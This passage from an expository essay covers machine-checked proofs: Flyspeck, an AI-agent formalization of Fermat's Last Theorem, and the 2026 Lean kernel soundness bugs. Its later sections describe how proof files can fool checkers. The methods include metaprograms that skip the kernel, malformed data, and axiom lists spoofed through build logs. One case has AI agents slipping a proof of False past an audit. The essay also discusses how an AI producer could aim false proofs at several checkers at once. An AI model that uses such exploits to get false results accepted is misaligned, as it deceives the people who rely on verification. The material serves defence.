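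The proof that the referees reviewed contained mistakes. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) lists errata, the most serious of which concerned the "main estimate", technically the hardest part of the text. People working on the formal proof later corrected hundreds of small errors. So even in terms of reliability, the referees did quite well at judging whether the conjecture was true but much less well at judging whether each step was right.

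In January 2003, Hales, frustrated by the delay, had announced a project to formalize the proof. He named it Flyspeck, after the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". The project finished in 2014. It took about half a million lines of code and an estimated 20 work years, spread over groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Hales and colleagues published the official account in a journal in 2017.

A good part of those 20 years went into mathematics, because the original proof was poorly suited to checking by computer. Each week, Hales asked himself whether to formalize the existing argument or improve it first, and until shortly before the end, improving it was always the better option. At one point his revised text was nearly 600 pages long, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007, Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up the space around the balls, which made the text much shorter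 but the calculations longer. Flyspeck therefore certifies the theorem through a reworked proof and doesn't certify the 1998 proof or its programs.

#### Three calculations, checked in different ways

The proof first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its nearest neighbors. It then describes the possible arrangements of neighbors in a counterexample as graphs, and a computer lists all the graphs (18,762 in the version the team formalized). The rest of the proof rules out each graph.

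This is where the 43,078 linear programs come in. For each one, the proof has to show that some set of linear inequalities has no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52, and no x and y can satisfy all four inequalities. Someone has to find the number 0.704, but after that the check is only arithmetic. (The formal version also uses an upper bound of 10 on each variable, so that x and y cancel exactly.) Flyspeck used an ordinary optimization program to find such multipliers and another program to correct its rounding errors. Neither program had to be trustworthy, because HOL Light checked the results. The checks took about 15 hours in total.

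The proof also relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. To prove that a function is negative over some range of inputs, the checker computes an interval certain to contain all the function's values over that range. If the interval lies entirely below zero, the inequality holds. If the interval is too wide to tell, the checker divides the range into smaller pieces and tries again. As with the linear programs, an untrusted search worked out how to divide the range, and HOL Light then used that division to prove the inequality.

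Even with this help, the formal check of the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on a cloud service in the summer of 2014. A second run, at Radboud University in October, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. The check was slow because every addition and multiplication in HOL Light goes through the primitive rules. Hales had earlier reworked the inequalities until an ordinary program could check them in about 10 hours. If those were hours on a single processor, the formal check took roughly 500 times as much computing.

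The team checked the list of graphs in Isabelle, which can translate a calculation into the programming language ML, run it as an ordinary program and accept the result as a theorem. The program went through about two billion graphs in a few hours. Later experiments suggested that HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours for the same task. Isabelle's method saves nearly all of that time, but anyone who accepts the result has to trust the translation and the ML system as well as the kernel.

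The project used two proof assistants, and HOL Light couldn't import the theorem about the list of graphs from the other one. Someone translated the theorem's statement by hand, and the HOL Light part of the proof takes it as an assumption. The translation involves no mathematical reasoning, but no kernel has checked it, and Hales calls it the weakest link in the entire project.

#### Build time and kernel time

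Flyspeck also shows that the logic may account for little of the time spent rechecking a proof. Running the source files of the main proof, without the three calculations, takes about five hours on one processor. The team also recorded the elementary steps that these files produce, and HOL Light can replay that recording in about 40 minutes. Most of the five hours is spent searching for steps that the recording already contains. This supports Rote's side of the exchange with Bauer, at least for people who want to recheck a proof more than once.

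Mark Adams, who made the recording, also replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. At least three parties have run the full set of checks: the team, the researcher Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. The twelve referees in the original review had been unable to check the proof fully.

A person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses Kepler's claim. In words, it says that for every packing of balls with radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centers inside a sphere of radius r is at most

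πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing by r³ turns the left side into the density and the right side into π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the sphere grows. The team left volume out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to check. They also proved basic facts about the remaining definitions, for instance that the absolute value of a negative number x is −x.

The other things an auditor has to check include the axioms, the hand-translated statement, the two copies of the list of graphs, and a modified version of HOL Light that the team used to combine inequalities from separate runs. Hales and colleagues think that only a small part of this work takes mathematical expertise, and that any trained user of the two proof assistants can do the rest. This is good evidence for the capability reading, since few such users could have refereed the original proof.

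### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Here is one way to state it in Lean:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Human review worked better for Fermat's Last Theorem than it had for the Kepler conjecture. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it, eventually with the help of Richard Taylor, and published a correct proof in 1995. By 2026, hardly any number theorist had doubts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalize a modern proof of the theorem, considers himself more paranoid than most of his colleagues, and he had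 said publicly that he was 99.9% sure.

Buzzard's project has £1 million in funding for the five years to 2029. He promised only that, in that time, he would reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic used agents based on its Claude models to formalize the whole proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a final count of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

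The agents used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. An agent picks a statement and proves it on the assumption that the statements below it in the graph are true, and other agents prove those. When every statement under the final theorem has a proof, so does the final theorem. According to DAPLab, the first attempts, made without the platform, failed because the agents lost track of the project and duplicated each other's work.

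Flyspeck had divided its work in much the same way. Hales notes that any formal proof of a lemma advances a project, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". A project leader who has to assess every contribution can work with only a limited number of contributors. If a kernel checks the proofs instead, the project can take on many more, so easy checking also makes proofs easier to produce.

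The kernel couldn't be used to judge whether a statement was worth trying to prove, however. Agents could spend effort on a false lemma without ever proving it, so they usually reviewed each other's statements before starting on a proof. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma that another then showed to be false, by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews were fallible, but a mistake could only waste time, since nothing false could get into the finished proof.

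People contributed the one-line statement of the theorem, encouragement and occasional instructions on priorities. They wrote no other Lean code and no mathematics, according to Anthropic. But the agents built on earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument from the 1990s, used Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics), and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of special cases. Buzzard found that the new argument only works for prime exponents of 17 or more, so the proof relies on the earlier formalization for the smaller ones.

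#### The rechecks

When the last statement was proved, the platform had only checked each theorem separately, against the statements of the theorems it relied on. One of the agents told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later the team built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything other than Lean's three standard axioms. Building the proof as one project removed the kind of gap that Flyspeck still has between its two proof assistants.

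Anthropic then ran nanoda, an independent checker, and comparator, which compares the theorem with a separately written statement and replays the proof through Lean's kernel. Both accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. In a post on his blog, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that "it checks out" and that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 cores.

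A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, with 512 GiB of memory. That is at most about 563 core-hours of processor time (5.87 × 96), since some cores may have been idle at times. The total also includes a lot of work besides checking, such as running tactics and filling in details that the source files omit. The kernel's share must be smaller, but Anthropic doesn't report it. If the ratio were the same as for the main part of Flyspeck, the kernel would account for about 75 core-hours, but this is only a guess because the two proof assistants work quite differently.

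Anthropic reports in its announcement that producing the proof took about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a language model writes. This is more than ten million tokens for every core-hour of the build. At $25 per million output tokens and five cents per core-hour, the output tokens would have cost $150,000 and the build $28. These prices are only illustrative, since the model was internal and Anthropic doesn't sell it. The gap is probably even larger, because agents also read a great deal of text, which adds to the cost of producing the proof.

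Judged by how much computation checking takes, that is a striking result, but the build also takes more than it needed to. The build time comes from Claude's assessment of the proof's weaknesses, which Anthropic published. Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. About 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, some of them 2,000 times higher than Lean's default. The project has about six times as many lines as Mathlib but takes nearly 20 times as long to compile, so an average line takes more than three times as long. Agents that can produce a million lines a day have less reason than people writing proofs by hand to avoid repetition and slow steps, so whoever checks the proof needs more computing time.

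Source files also need upkeep. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean and a matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 needed individual repairs. The theorem was still proved, but someone who wants to build on it with current software has to redo part of the formalization every time the software changes.

For a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though, a person has to read only the list of axioms and the theorem's statement, which involves just whole numbers, addition and powers. They don't have to check the many advanced definitions inside the proof.

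### Who pays for formalization

| | Four color theorem | Kepler conjecture | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What human referees could settle** | The part done by hand, with great tedium | Strong conviction after years of review, but no certification | Found a serious gap in 1993; number theorists accepted the 1995 proof |
| **Producing the formal proof** | Five years from first attempt to completion | About 20 work years | 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens |
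| **Checking it by computer** | A few minutes for the charge rules in the 1997 proof, before full formalization | 40 minutes (replay) or 5 hours (source files) for the main proof; about 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities | At most 563 core-hours for a full build, including the kernel's share |
| **What a person still had to read** | Statement and definitions | Statement, definitions, axioms, a hand translation and a modified proof assistant | One-line statement and list of axioms |

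Until recently, proofs that were easy to check took a great deal of work to formalize. At 1,800 working hours a year, Flyspeck's 20 work years come to about 36,000 hours of skilled labor. Its 5,000 processor-hours would cost $250 at the same five cents an hour. Other large projects also took a long time. Gonthier's team later spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper that introduced the platform, reports that volunteers took about eighteen months to complete the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a recent theorem by Peter Scholze, and that such work was open only to people who were expert in both the mathematics and proof assistants.

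Whether these cases support the claim that judging is easier than doing depends on who has to formalize the proof. Hales worked on the Kepler conjecture full time from January 1994 and Ferguson joined him in 1995, so the original proof took roughly eight person-years. Formalizing it took another 20. If the producer has to formalize the proof, producing it took about 28 person-years and judging it took a few thousand hours of computer time. But the editors of the *Annals* had received an ordinary proof and wanted to know whether it was correct. For them, formalization would have been part of the judging, which would then have taken more than twice as much work as the proof itself.

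Both ways of counting are reasonable. A judge who can demand a formal proof can leave the work of translation to the producer, but one who must take work as it arrives, as referees usually do, has to get the proof translated or do without a formal version. For decades, nearly everyone did without. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein 2025) quotes a 1979 article's claim that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". It presents case studies to show that authors can often include checked proofs in their papers with reasonable effort, so the work was already becoming manageable for some kinds of proofs before AI agents took over most of the labor.

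The Fermat project reduced the human work of formalization by much more. Buzzard describes the formalized material as thousands of pages of literature. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a week. At that rate, 2,000 pages would take one person about 40 years, and this material is much harder. According to a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, and the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir".

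We should be somewhat careful about generalizing from this project. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the proof, but we have only Anthropic's own account of the 11 days, the six billion tokens and the small amount of human help. Buzzard wonders whether the company spent more than his £1 million. Judging by the rough prices above, the output tokens alone probably cost less than that, but input, failed attempts and salaries could make the total a good deal higher.

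Smaller projects may no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. But it is a well-known result, as is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is one of the most closely studied in mathematics. Agents that formalize a new paper may find that it skips steps or relies on results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down. Somebody then has to supply the missing mathematics, which can take much more work than translating what is there.

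Buzzard thinks formalization will be most useful here. He expects machines to flag incomplete arguments in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory that he has worried about for some time. A failed formalization would be informative but less conclusive than a successful one, because if the agents get stuck on a step, the step may be wrong or they may have missed an argument that an expert would consider obvious.

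For new results, translating a proof into formal language may no longer be a separate task. Anthropic says that Claude formalized many of its own recent results while it was still working out the proofs, and that it seems to use the partly finished Lean code to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation. Those who work this way have their own reasons to write formal proofs, so referees get them without having to ask.

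## Whether the checking program can be made to accept a false proof

The kernel that accepted the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is software, so it can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Even one is serious, because everything follows from a contradiction. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true, can then prove any statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in algebra that used Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent".

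The rarity of soundness bugs in kernels is reassuring mainly about honest proofs. A mathematician's mistakes are unrelated to the kernel's bugs, so a flawed proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. But a producer who wants a false result accepted can search for a bug, and if the kernel has one, more attempts give the producer more chances to find it. In 2026, people began using AI systems for this kind of search and found many bugs.

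### Why a proof file is risky to open

Lean can be made to display a false theorem even when the kernel's rules have no bug. Like the source files of LCF systems, a Lean file is a program, so a judge who compiles it runs the producer's code, often in the same process as the kernel. Such code, which Lean users call a metaprogram, can add a statement to Lean's records without a kernel check or interfere with the memory that the kernel reads.

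A file can also mislead a reader without making the checker accept a false proof. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes a file that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean's official tools at the time reported no problem and displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January 2026, gave a short but invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof contained a natural number that was malformed in memory, and the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results for its size. Two programs for rechecking doubtful proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted it. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix about five and a half hours after the post.

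Comparator, the tool that later rechecked the Fermat proof, rejected Hanson's file. Its developers designed it on the assumption that whatever the producer sends is hostile. In outline, it works like this:

1. Someone the judge trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator compiles the submission in a process with restricted permissions and no network access.
3. It exports the result as text, which describes the definitions and proofs but can't run.
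4. It reads the text back in, compares the theorem with the trusted statement and replays the proof through Lean's kernel.

The third step turned Hanson's malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer passed. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, explained in the same discussion that a checker that loads Lean's compiled files copies the producer's data straight into its own memory. The only consistent defense he saw was not to load them. He said everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts for speed. He wanted comparator to be impossible to trick without finding a real bug in the kernel.

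Vlad Tsyrklevich asked in the discussion who, apart from AI companies, would care whether someone gamed a Lean proof. He was more worried that opening a stranger's proof could compromise his computer. That priority is sensible for mathematicians who write their own proofs or know the people who do.

Checking the list of axioms a proof depends on is another defense, and takes the least work, but the judge has to get the list from a reliable source. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) posted a contradiction that depended on how compiled code behaved, although `#print axioms` reported no axioms. He suggested turning that dependence into an axiom so that it would appear in the list. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses Lean to check control systems. Its first audit read the list from the build log, which code in the submitted file could also write to, and AI agents reviewing the audit got a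 proof of `False` past it. The audit now works out the dependencies with a separate program.

### The bugs of 2026

With Comparator and a reliable list of axioms in place, the main remaining target is the kernel itself. During the year, Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven soundness bugs in Rocq. People also found two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and, from July on, a series of bugs in Lean's own kernel.

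Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When checking one kind of definition, the kernel failed to look for undefined variables. The July 22 version of Lean fixed the bug. According to its release notes, a malicious metaprogram could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Metaprograms running there already had cruder ways to do the same thing, and comparator wasn't affected.

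The next bug did affect comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked with `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date accepted it. Lawrence Paulson wrote about the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, and said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

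*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, explains the error. When a data type contains other data types in a certain way, the kernel first converts it into a simpler type and then checks the simpler type. If a parameter of the original type went unused, it disappeared in the conversion, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. Ordinary Lean files can't exploit this, because another part of Lean checks what was supplied before the declaration reaches the kernel. A metaprogram can bypass that check by sending the declaration directly to the kernel. The faulty declaration also survives export to text, so comparator passed it to the same kernel, which accepted it. Böving had allowed for this exception in January.

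On July 28, three days after Kumar's proof became public, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version of Lean the same day.

Lean's release notes for August 10 list five soundness fixes, including the two from July. One of the other three also affected comparator, unless its users ran a checker such as nanoda as well. The same release added several checks that make new bugs harder to exploit but don't fix any known ones.

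*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affected a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave one answer and its compiled version gave another, so a proof that relied on both could derive a contradiction. Someone opened a fix for the bug's memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the developers merged it about three hours after the report. Another contributor fixed the remaining disagreement five days after the report. Anyone who checked the proof's list of axioms would have seen from the start that something was wrong, because the list included a fourth axiom that in effect assumes the compiler is trustworthy.

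Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes for September 14 describe them:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and drew further conclusions from them, so its answers came to depend on the order of earlier questions. An OpenAI agent turned this into two distinct exploits.
- A test for whether something is a proposition answered "no" in cases where the kernel should have rejected the term.
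- A counter that keeps track of memory could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. This fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports compiled Lean programs, including the kernel.

All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers and hardly at all to people who compile only their own work. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions can lead Lean to unsound results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes the runtime and the arithmetic library, which a count of the kernel's lines leaves out.

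Several of these bugs involve Lean's built-in support for data types. HOL Light leaves such types out of its kernel and constructs them from its primitive rules, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. Lean's richer logic is convenient for mathematicians, but it requires more kernel code, which leaves more room for bugs.

### Two checkers and a proof aimed at both

The usual advice is to recheck an important proof with a second program. Suppose that two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand. (The rate is invented, since nobody has a good way to measure it.) The chance that both accept a given false proof is

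P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If the programs' errors are unrelated, the last factor is still 1 in 1,000, and the product is 1 in a million. If the second program shares some of the first one's mistakes, the last factor is larger. If it is 1 in 10, for example, the product is 1 in 10,000. If the second program is a translation of the first that keeps its bugs, the last factor is close to 1, and the second check adds almost nothing.

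Even when the errors are unrelated, the product describes a false proof that turns up by accident. A producer can try a million false proofs on both checkers at home and submit only those that pass. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

This still overrates the checkers, because the producer doesn't have to guess. Lean and nanoda are open source, so a producer can read the code, find a bug in each and try to combine them. The risk then depends mainly on whether each checker has a bug the producer can find, and hardly at all on how often it is wrong about ordinary false proofs. Suppose a producer with a given budget finds a usable bug in any particular checker half the time, and the bugs can be combined. Then the producer gets past two checkers 25% of the time and three 12.5% of the time. Each additional checker halves the risk instead of dividing it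 by a thousand.

Kumar's proof was aimed at both Lean's kernel and an old version of nanoda. Current versions of nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug. Nanoda checked the spot that the kernel skipped, but the old version failed to check a name elsewhere, and Kumar's proof put something in the skipped spot that the old version would accept. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug separately, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. De Moura writes that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that both bugs came to light around the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

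The record for other bugs shows how far the errors of these checkers really are independent:

| Bug in Lean's kernel or runtime | Did nanoda have it? | Did Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (fixed July 28) | No, but an older version had a different bug that the same proof exploited | Yes |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions (fixed September 14) | No, it caught both exploits | Not reported |
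| Faulty test for propositions (fixed September 14) | Yes | Believed not |
| Overflowing memory counter (fixed September 14) | No | It runs on the affected runtime |

The faulty test for propositions matters most to people who rely on a second checker, because a false proof could pass both programs by exploiting that one bug. Lean4Lean had the July bug because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. People who write a second checker for the same logic often start from the first one's code or documentation, and they may repeat a mistake even when they write every line themselves. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is "unlikely to be present in another". That is probably true of most bugs, but a single shared bug could be enough for a producer to get a false proof past both checkers.

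Two checkers can also fail together because they parse the same input differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system of checkers that AI agents built for the output of automated solvers. The system's formal definition of a query language failed four of six independent reviews, although the system's own validator reported full success every time. In one of those reviews, two components split a specially written symbol differently, so the system reported a bogus query as both validated and certified. Each component had worked correctly for the way it had split the text. The agents' own tests had also passed, and a reviewer found the flaw only by using a specific counterexample.

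### Checkers that come with a proof

Tests can't show that a kernel has no soundness bugs, because that is a claim about every possible input. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that the safety of any other program is the same kind of claim, and that the same remedies apply: an independent verifier, a kernel small enough for people to check, or a proof that the kernel is correct.

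Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean addresses the last of these. It is a complete checker for Lean written in Lean, so one can prove theorems about it in Lean. It can recheck all of Mathlib, taking 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro reports proving parts of the checker correct, and the work has exposed one soundness bug. But the proofs evidently didn't cover the ported code that had the July bug. MetaCoq is a similar project for Rocq, with a verified checker for a large part of Rocq's logic.

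Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the reason Harrison added an assumption when he verified HOL Light, also limits these projects. A proof in Lean that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False` would also prove that the logic is consistent, so these projects need an assumption from outside the logic. MetaCoq assumes that computations in Rocq's logic always finish. For Lean, logicians have shown that the logic is consistent if standard set theory with added axioms about certain very large infinite sets is consistent.

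For many theorems, the reader only has to assume that the logic is consistent. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If it were false, Lean could prove by simple arithmetic that some specific numbers satisfy the equation, which would contradict a Lean proof of the theorem. So if Lean has a proof of the theorem and its logic is consistent, the theorem is true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* makes this point for all theorems of this form, and adds that other theorems need the stronger assumption that the logic is sound.

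The bugs of 2026 were all in the software that implements Lean's logic, so they are no reason to doubt the logic itself. De Moura says this explicitly about the July bug. A verified checker therefore addresses the right problem, but the proof covers only the checker's program, not the compiler, the runtime or the hardware. The overflowing memory counter was a fault outside the checker's program, so a proof that Lean4Lean applies the rules correctly wouldn't have ruled it out.

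By November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the help of Claude, was about 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that it was correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had run several independent checkers on an exported copy that couldn't run any code. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, came with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's theorem, such a guarantee must rely on an assumption beyond Lean's own axioms.

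An extra check takes little time. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran the checks himself, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds and con-leche 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, although five of them first hit a computation limit that Sutherland had to raise.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Apart from errors in the statement, that is right, but it leaves open how likely such a coincidence is. It is extremely unlikely for an honest proof. For a proof built to get past these particular checkers, the likelihood would depend on how well the builder could search for bugs, and the verified checkers would be the hardest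 to get past.

### De Moura's case and the replies

De Moura argues in *Who Watches the Provers?* that open and diverse checkers can survive this kind of pressure. The events of summer 2026 largely support him. Outsiders could find the bugs because the code was public, and the developers fixed them quickly and publicly. Kumar's proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda rejected it. In the postmortem, de Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs current. In its notes on the July fix, the organization that develops Lean promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers.

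In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) draw the opposite lesson from what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs". They argue that formal proof only hides the need for trust behind layers of software. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can insert malicious code that doesn't appear in any program's source. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma gets into a shared library and makes everything provable. With millions of machine-written proofs that nobody reads, the falsehood could spread far before anyone noticed.

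Nanoda and Lean's kernel had unrelated bugs, so DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to say that nanoda failed on the Collatz proof because it shared a blind spot with the kernel. The faulty test for propositions would have supported their point better. They are also wrong that a reader has to trust the language model that produced the argument, just as a user of HOL Light doesn't have to trust `REAL_ARITH`. Thompson's problem is real, but using checkers written in different languages and built with different compilers makes it harder to exploit. DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger case against the Lean website's claim that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which nobody should make after July.

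A better reply to de Moura is that public code may help the producer of a proof more than the defenders, if the producer is better than everyone else at finding bugs. Selsam, who found the bugs in September, had internal OpenAI models that outsiders couldn't use. A few weeks later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, 162 of them with proofs that Lean had checked. So the same company was producing proofs in bulk and had some of the best tools for finding bugs in the checker. It reported the bugs, but nothing about open checkers required it to, and the public record shows only the bugs that somebody chose to report. A false proof of a plausible lemma would also attract much less attention than a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

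De Moura's side can answer that a proof's text is fixed once the producer hands it over, so anyone can run it through next year's checkers as well as today's. For a false theorem to stand, an AI system has to get its proof past every later version of today's checkers and any new ones, and each rerun takes the judge perhaps half an hour. The same applies to a false lemma in a library, because the maintainers can recheck the whole library after every fix. Rechecking makes it very hard to keep a false theorem in circulation for long, but the correction will come too late for someone who has already run a program because they relied on a false proof that it was safe.

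## Judging whether a formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free kernel would establish only the formal statement it was given. Anyone relying on the theorem also has to know what that statement means, and most of the dispute about machine-checked proof is over how hard that is to know.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined handing someone a few computer files and saying they contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought the recipient should ask two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is about whether the files contain a valid derivation, which a small checker can determine. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about whether the formula at the end of the derivation really means that Fermat's equation has no solutions. Pollack argued that no machine can answer the second question, because it requires comparing a formal statement with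 an informal one. Readers have to rely on their own understanding of the logic, the assumptions and the definitions.

He also thought this was no harder than the same task for an ordinary proof, since a journal reader also has to work out what the theorem claims. That seems a bit optimistic. A journal reader can see from the proof how the author uses each term, and will mentally exclude any silly case the author forgot to rule out. A formal statement leaves nothing implicit, but someone who reads only the statement loses the proof's help and must also know the proof assistant's conventions.

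The displayed statement can misrepresent the formula that was checked, because the kernel works on an internal representation and another part of the software prints the text people read. Suppose a system let a user introduce a constant named `2` and define it as 3. It could then display the theorem 1 + 2 = 4, which is true only because `2` here means 3. The file by Rute that displays 1 + 0 = 0 works similarly. Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named the problem after Pollack and proposed a test: a system should correctly read back any formula it prints. The imaginary system fails because it would read the printed `2` as the number two.

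A system that printed "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true" would still pass the test, so Mark Adams, who replayed the Flyspeck proof in HOL Zero, added a requirement he called faithfulness. Ken Kubota points out in a mailing-list message that Wiedijk and Adams both took the role of a malicious user to see what they could make various systems display. Comparator removes much of this risk because the judge supplies the statement.

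### A provable version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it. But here is a theorem that looks like it, with a proof that takes one line:

```
theorem goldbach_wrong (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨4, 0, fun h4 => absurd h4 (by norm_num)⟩
```

The symbol `∃` means "there exist", and the arrow means "if … then". So the statement means that there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, they add up to n. The proof uses p = 4 and q = 0. The remaining step is to show that if 4 and 0 are both prime, they add up to n. In logic, an "if … then" claim is true whenever the "if" part is false, and 4 isn't prime, so the claim is true, which completes the proof.

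The right version joins the conditions with "and":

```
∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

Now 4 doesn't work, because p has to be prime. The mistake is easy to make because the arrow is correct after "for all". "For all p, if p is prime, then …" restricts the claim to primes, but "there exists p such that, if p is prime, …" can be proved by choosing a p that isn't prime.

A careful reader would probably notice the arrow, but there are other ways to find the mistake. The proof never uses the assumption that n is even, which is suspicious. One can also test the statement on a number for which it should fail. The number 11 is not the sum of two primes, because one of them would have to be 2 and the other 9, which isn't prime. So the correct formula is false for n = 11, but the wrong one is still provable.

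### Common mistakes

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers in Lean. Many of the mistakes they describe are as small as the wrong arrow. The examples in this table are simpler than theirs:

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | "Let n be less than 3 and greater than 5" | Any conclusion follows |
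| Subtraction of natural numbers | In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | (a − b) + b = a is false for a = 2 and b = 3 |
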